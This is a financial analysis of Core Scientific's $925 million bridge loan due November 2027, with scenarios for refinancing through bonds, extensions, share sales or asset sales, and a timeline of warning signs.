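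Faridi (2026) reported in *Riot Platforms Shares Fall Sharply As $573 Million Bridge Loan Nears December* that Riot, another bitcoin miner that has moved into data centers, has to repay its own bridge loan by December 31. If Riot and similar companies sell bonds to the same investors this winter, Core Scientific may have to offer a higher interest rate.

A bond sale in the first half of 2027 seems more likely than not, because AMD's rent can cover the interest even at 10%. The size is harder to predict. Investors who don't want to finance several early-stage sites might still lend against Pecos, where construction is most advanced. A $2 billion issue at 10% would repay the November loan and leave about $740 million to finish the Pecos building, but Core Scientific would need other money for Hunt County, Muskogee, Auburn and Dalton.

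## What happens if the bonds are late

The harm from a late bond sale would depend mostly on whether Core Scientific could pay its interest and its contractors while it waited.

### Third-quarter results

The company's revenue rose from $164.2 million in the second quarter of 2026 to $232.9 million in the third, including $215.4 million from colocation, according to Basis Desk's *Core Scientific Q3 Colocation Revenue Hits $215M* (2026). Adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation, amortization and other items the company chooses to exclude) rose from $41.1 million to $133.6 million.

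Core Scientific also reported net income of $1.18 billion, about five times its revenue. This figure doesn't help show whether the company can pay its debts, because it came mainly from a change in the value of warrants, which the company records as a liability. When the share price falls, the warrants lose value, so the liability shrinks, and accounting rules count the decrease as income. The company had more than 100 million warrants outstanding in March, so a $10 fall in the share price would add roughly $1 billion to its reported profit without bringing in any cash.

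In the second quarter the company reported a loss of $1.16 billion, presumably because the opposite happened. The two quarters' results almost cancel out. Most of these swings should end in January, when the Tranche 1 warrants expire.

### What the company owes

The table lists the debts in the order they fall due. The amounts for the convertible notes are from the end of March.

| Debt | Amount | Interest rate | Due | Security |
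|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge loan | $925 million | SOFR plus 3.50 points, rising to 4.75 | November 22, 2027 | Collateral from the borrowing subsidiaries (probably the new sites) and the parent's guarantee |
| August credit line | Nothing drawn at signing, $100 million available | SOFR plus 1.75 points | August 2029, or a year later if the company extends it | First-priority lien on substantially all the parent's assets |
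| Older convertible notes | $460 million | 3% | September 1, 2029 | None |
| Newer convertible notes | $625 million | 0% | June 15, 2031 | None |
| April bonds | $3.3 billion | 7.75% | 2031 | The five CoreWeave campuses |

*Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining* (Ehsan, 2026) puts the company's long-term debt before the bridge loan at about $4.3 billion. The bonds and convertible notes add up to slightly more, probably because companies subtract the cost of selling debt from the amount on their balance sheets.

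The table leaves out the letters of credit, which become debt only if a utility draws on one. The company also pays 0.25% a year on the unused part of the August package, which is at most $1.5 million a year (Core Scientific, 2026).

The bridge loan is the only large debt due before 2029. If Core Scientific can replace it with longer-term debt, the company will have almost two years before its next large repayment.

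### Can the company pay the interest?

Annualized third-quarter adjusted EBITDA is about $534 million, or about 1.6 times the $327 million in yearly interest on the April bonds and the bridge loan. Adding interest on the older convertible notes barely changes the ratio.

The ratio of 1.6 is a big improvement, since earnings at the second-quarter rate would have covered only half of the same interest. But the ratio overstates how comfortable the company's position is.

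Adjusted EBITDA doesn't include construction costs. Core Scientific's capital spending was $985.1 million in the third quarter alone, according to Basis Desk. That is nearly twice the adjusted EBITDA it would earn in a year at the current rate.

The ratio also leaves out the discount that lets CoreWeave recover its construction costs. The company's 2027 forecast includes $301 million for this discount and some maintenance, based on all 590 megawatts. The proportional amount for the 485 megawatts that were earning rent in September is about $247 million. Subtracting that from $534 million leaves $287 million, which is less than the interest. This calculation is rough because it applies one year's forecast to another year's earnings, but it suggests that the company doesn't yet have spare cash.

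Only about $39 million of CoreWeave's rent is likely to reach the parent in 2027, so the interest on the bridge loan will have to come mostly from borrowed money or the parent's savings.

However, the ratio leaves out rent that hasn't started. CoreWeave's last 105 megawatts should add about $152 million of revenue a year, before costs, and a full first building at Pecos would add more than that.

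### How long the cash could last

Core Scientific had $1.74 billion in liquidity and debt service reserves at the end of September, down from $2.60 billion three months earlier. The reserve for the April bonds started at about $340 million, so the company had roughly $1.4 billion for everything else. The bridge loan added about $898 million after fees and its own interest reserve, bringing that amount to about $2.3 billion.

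The total fell by $860 million in the third quarter, which included the $444 million Polaris purchase that Insider Monkey's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Just Spent $444 Million on More Power* dates to August 14. Without the purchase, the total would have fallen by about $416 million, and at that rate the money would last into early 2028. If it kept falling by $860 million a quarter, the money would run out around the end of May 2027, almost six months before the loan is due.

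Core Scientific doesn't need to make another purchase like Polaris, but it still has most of the work on the AMD sites to do. It also has almost no bitcoin left to sell. Its digital assets fell from $222 million at the end of 2025 to $2.7 million in September.

Shareholders therefore have two deadlines to worry about. One is November 22, 2027, which the loan agreement sets. The other is the day the company can no longer pay its contractors, which could come months earlier.

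### Bonds by March 2027

If Core Scientific sells $3 billion of bonds at 9.25% and repays the bridge loan on March 31, the loan will have cost about $40.8 million and the company will have about $1.6 billion left for construction.

The bond sale would also add about $278 million a year to the company's interest bill, bringing it to about $547 million, slightly more than the $534 million the company now earns in a year. An 18-month reserve would cover the new interest until the end of September 2028. By then AMD should be paying for at least half of its capacity, about 265 megawatts, which would bring in about $390 million a year.

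A successful sale would give the company about a year and a half to get the AMD halls open. If Pecos opened six months late, the company would lose about $136 million of rent but wouldn't have to negotiate with its bankers at the same time. This is by far the best case for shareholders, even though the company would owe more than it does now.

### Bonds in the autumn

If the company can't sell bonds until the autumn and repays the loan on September 30, 2027, the interest would be about $65 million instead of $26 million. With fees, the loan would cost about $80 million. The extra $40 million is about 12 cents a share. Delayed syndication fees would add to that.

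The delay could pay for itself. If Pecos opens on schedule, AMD will be paying rent by the autumn, so investors might accept a lower interest rate. A rate half a percentage point lower on $2 billion of bonds would save $10 million a year, recovering the delay's $40 million cost in four years.

Paying for construction in the meantime would be harder. From October 2026, the company could use no more than about $540 million a quarter if it is to have $150 million left on September 30, much less than it used in the third quarter. Exercised warrants could bring in up to $659 million more, if the lenders let the company keep it. Otherwise, it might have to slow work at Hunt County, Muskogee, Auburn and Dalton to protect Pecos.

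Late bonds would also be a problem for the next annual report. Core Scientific filed its *Form 10-K* (2026) on March 2, so the next one is likely around the same date in 2027, when the bridge loan will be due in less than nine months. American accounting rules require managers to consider whether the company can pay everything that falls due within a year after they issue the accounts. They can count a plan to refinance only if it will probably succeed, which is hard to show when investors haven't yet agreed to buy the bonds.

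The report might therefore have to mention "substantial doubt" about the company's ability to stay in business. Such a warning can frighten suppliers and tenants, and many loan agreements treat one from the auditor as a default. They often make an exception if the only cause is a loan that is about to fall due. Cash from the warrants could help the company avoid the warning, and a bond sale before March would remove the problem.

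### No bonds by November 22, 2027

In this case Core Scientific would need $925 million from somewhere else, or $1.125 billion if it had borrowed the last $200 million. It would have to start looking well before November, and it would probably try the following options in this order.

The banks could extend the loan, or a private lender could refinance it. Banks often prefer an extension to taking over half-built data centers, so an extension is the most likely outcome if the projects are otherwise going well. The banks would probably ask for a fee, a higher rate and more collateral.

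Loans to weaker borrowers give an idea of the price. Fermi, which is developing a large power and data center site in Texas, pays 12.3% to 16.9% on loans for turbines and other equipment, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At those rates, borrowing $925 million would cost $114 million to $156 million a year, compared with about $83 million at the bridge loan's highest rate. Core Scientific should get a lower rate than Fermi because it has signed leases that AMD backs. Existing shareholders would bear the extra interest but keep full ownership of the company.

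**Selling shares.** If the share price had fallen to $6 by then, the company would have to sell about 154 million new shares to raise $925 million. Each existing shareholder's stake would shrink by almost a third, based on today's share count. The company could sell the shares all at once at a discount, or gradually. If it limited sales to a tenth of early October's trading volume, it would need about 135 trading days and would have to begin in May. The lenders would get all their money back, and existing shareholders would bear the whole cost.

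Even if Core Scientific sold the Polaris power in Muskogee and the Hunt County site for the $677 million it paid, it would still be $248 million short. A buyer who knew about the deadline would offer less, and a 25% discount would cut the proceeds to about $508 million. Any construction already done would add to the price, but AMD's leases and its right to reserve more capacity could deter some buyers.

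A seller would also need to sign a deal by about mid-August 2027 if closing took about three months, as it did for the Polaris deal. Shareholders would lose the site's future profits and bear any discount on the sale price.

If all of this failed and the loan went into default, the lenders could claim the collateral and demand payment from the parent. Other creditors might also be able to demand early repayment, because debt agreements commonly treat a default on another large debt as a default on their own. The parent would probably file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, as it did in 2022. The April bonds, which the parent doesn't guarantee, might not be part of that bankruptcy.

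The following table shows who would lose money after a default. It covers everything the parent owns, including any value in the CoreWeave sites above what is owed on the April bonds. For simplicity, it assumes the bridge lenders have first claim on all these assets and leaves out legal costs, contractors and the August lenders.

| Value of the assets | Bridge lenders receive | Convertible noteholders receive | Left for shareholders |
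|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | $925 million | $1.085 billion | $490 million, or $1.52 a share |
| $1.5 billion | $925 million | $575 million | Nothing |
| $800 million | $800 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Shareholders lose first, then the convertible noteholders, who have no collateral. In late November investors valued the same assets at about $5.7 billion, counting the company's stock market value, the convertible notes and the bridge loan. Their value would have to fall by about 65% before the noteholders lost anything. That is a large fall, but a half-built data center without a committed tenant can be worth far less than it cost.

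Default seems unlikely because the bridge loan is small compared with the assets and the lenders have good reason to extend it. A costly extension or a badly timed share sale is a more likely problem.

### How trouble would begin

Late construction is the most likely cause. The best public measure of progress is the number of megawatts for which tenants are paying rent, which the company reports each quarter. NewsBTC similarly says that a site a tenant has accepted is better evidence than a long list of planned ones. Tenants were paying for 485 megawatts in September, and Ehsan reports that roughly 100 more were in testing before their transfer to CoreWeave. The total should therefore be close to 590 in the first-quarter results, due around early May. If it is still near 500 while capital spending stays high, the work is behind schedule.

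Delays at Pecos would be more serious, because the new bonds depend on AMD. Each month of delay in the first building would cost about $23 million in rent. Investors may notice the problem before any rent is missed if the company moves its date from "first half of 2027" to "second half" or stops giving one.

A dispute with a tenant could be harder to spot. Core Scientific has to file an 8-K within four business days if it ends or makes a major change to an important contract, but a tenant can pay late for weeks without triggering a filing. Late rent would appear in the quarterly accounts as a rise in receivables, the money that customers owe. CoreWeave's rent is about $59 million a month, so one missed payment should be visible, but the dispute could be four months old by the time the accounts came out. CoreWeave's bond prices would give an earlier warning, since they would probably fall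 before it stopped paying rent.

If Texas refused to confirm the status of Pecos, the refusal would appear in ERCOT's December report or the commission's decision afterward. Core Scientific would lose access to the last $200 million, but it would have less to repay in November. The bigger danger is that bond investors would stop trusting the site's power supply. A refusal that affected only the additional 300 megawatts would do much less harm, because the site already has 300 megawatts and the first AMD building needs 185 for its tenant.

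A closed bond market would be the greatest danger to this loan, because the company could do everything else right and still be unable to repay it. The simplest warning sign is the price of the April bonds, which was about 93 cents on the dollar in late November. At 85 cents, the yield would be about 12%. If new bonds had to pay that much, AMD's rent from the first Pecos building could support about $1.75 billion of debt, about $370 million less than the building costs. Canceled bond sales by other data center companies would be another sign.

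One of these causes can also lead to another. For example, a construction delay could lower the share price, and the company could then fail the market value test. A fall in the price of the April bonds in the same month as a construction delay would be much more worrying than either one alone, which may be only a setback.

### Dates to watch

Some of these dates are estimates based on when the company did the same thing in 2026.

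| Date | Event | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| December 10, 2026 | ERCOT reports on its audit of data center projects | Problems with Pecos |
| December 17, 2026 | The Texas commission meets | No confirmation of the Pecos site's status |
| December 31, 2026 | Riot's bridge loan falls due; Core Scientific's liquidity test under the August package | Riot has to pay much more to refinance |
| January 23, 2027 | Tranche 1 warrants expire | A share price below $6.81, or little cash from the warrants |
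| About February 11 | Last practical day to sell bonds using the third-quarter accounts | No sale has begun |
| Around March 1 | Annual report | A warning of substantial doubt, or a later date for Dalton or Pecos |
| March 9 | First delayed syndication fee, if the timetable matches the March 2026 loan | The loan is still outstanding |
| March 31 | End of the first quarter and another liquidity test | No bonds, and no new date for selling them |
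| April 9 | ERCOT's Batch Zero study results are due | Little or no power for the additional 300 megawatts at Pecos |
| Early May | First-quarter results | Far fewer than 590 megawatts paying rent |
| May 22 | The loan's margin rises to 4.25 points | The company begins selling many new shares |
| June 30 | Expected start of AMD's rent at Pecos, at the latest; liquidity test | No hall handed over, or cash close to the minimum |
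| Late July | Second-quarter results | No rent from AMD and no bond sale |
| Mid-August | Last practical time to agree on selling a site | A rushed sale at a low price |
| August 20 | The margin rises to 4.75 points | No talks about an extension |
| September 30 | Liquidity test | The company slows construction to save cash |
| November 4 | Last day to begin a bond sale as quick as April's and close it before the deadline | No sale and no extension |
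| November 22, 2027 | The bridge loan is due | The company misses the payment |
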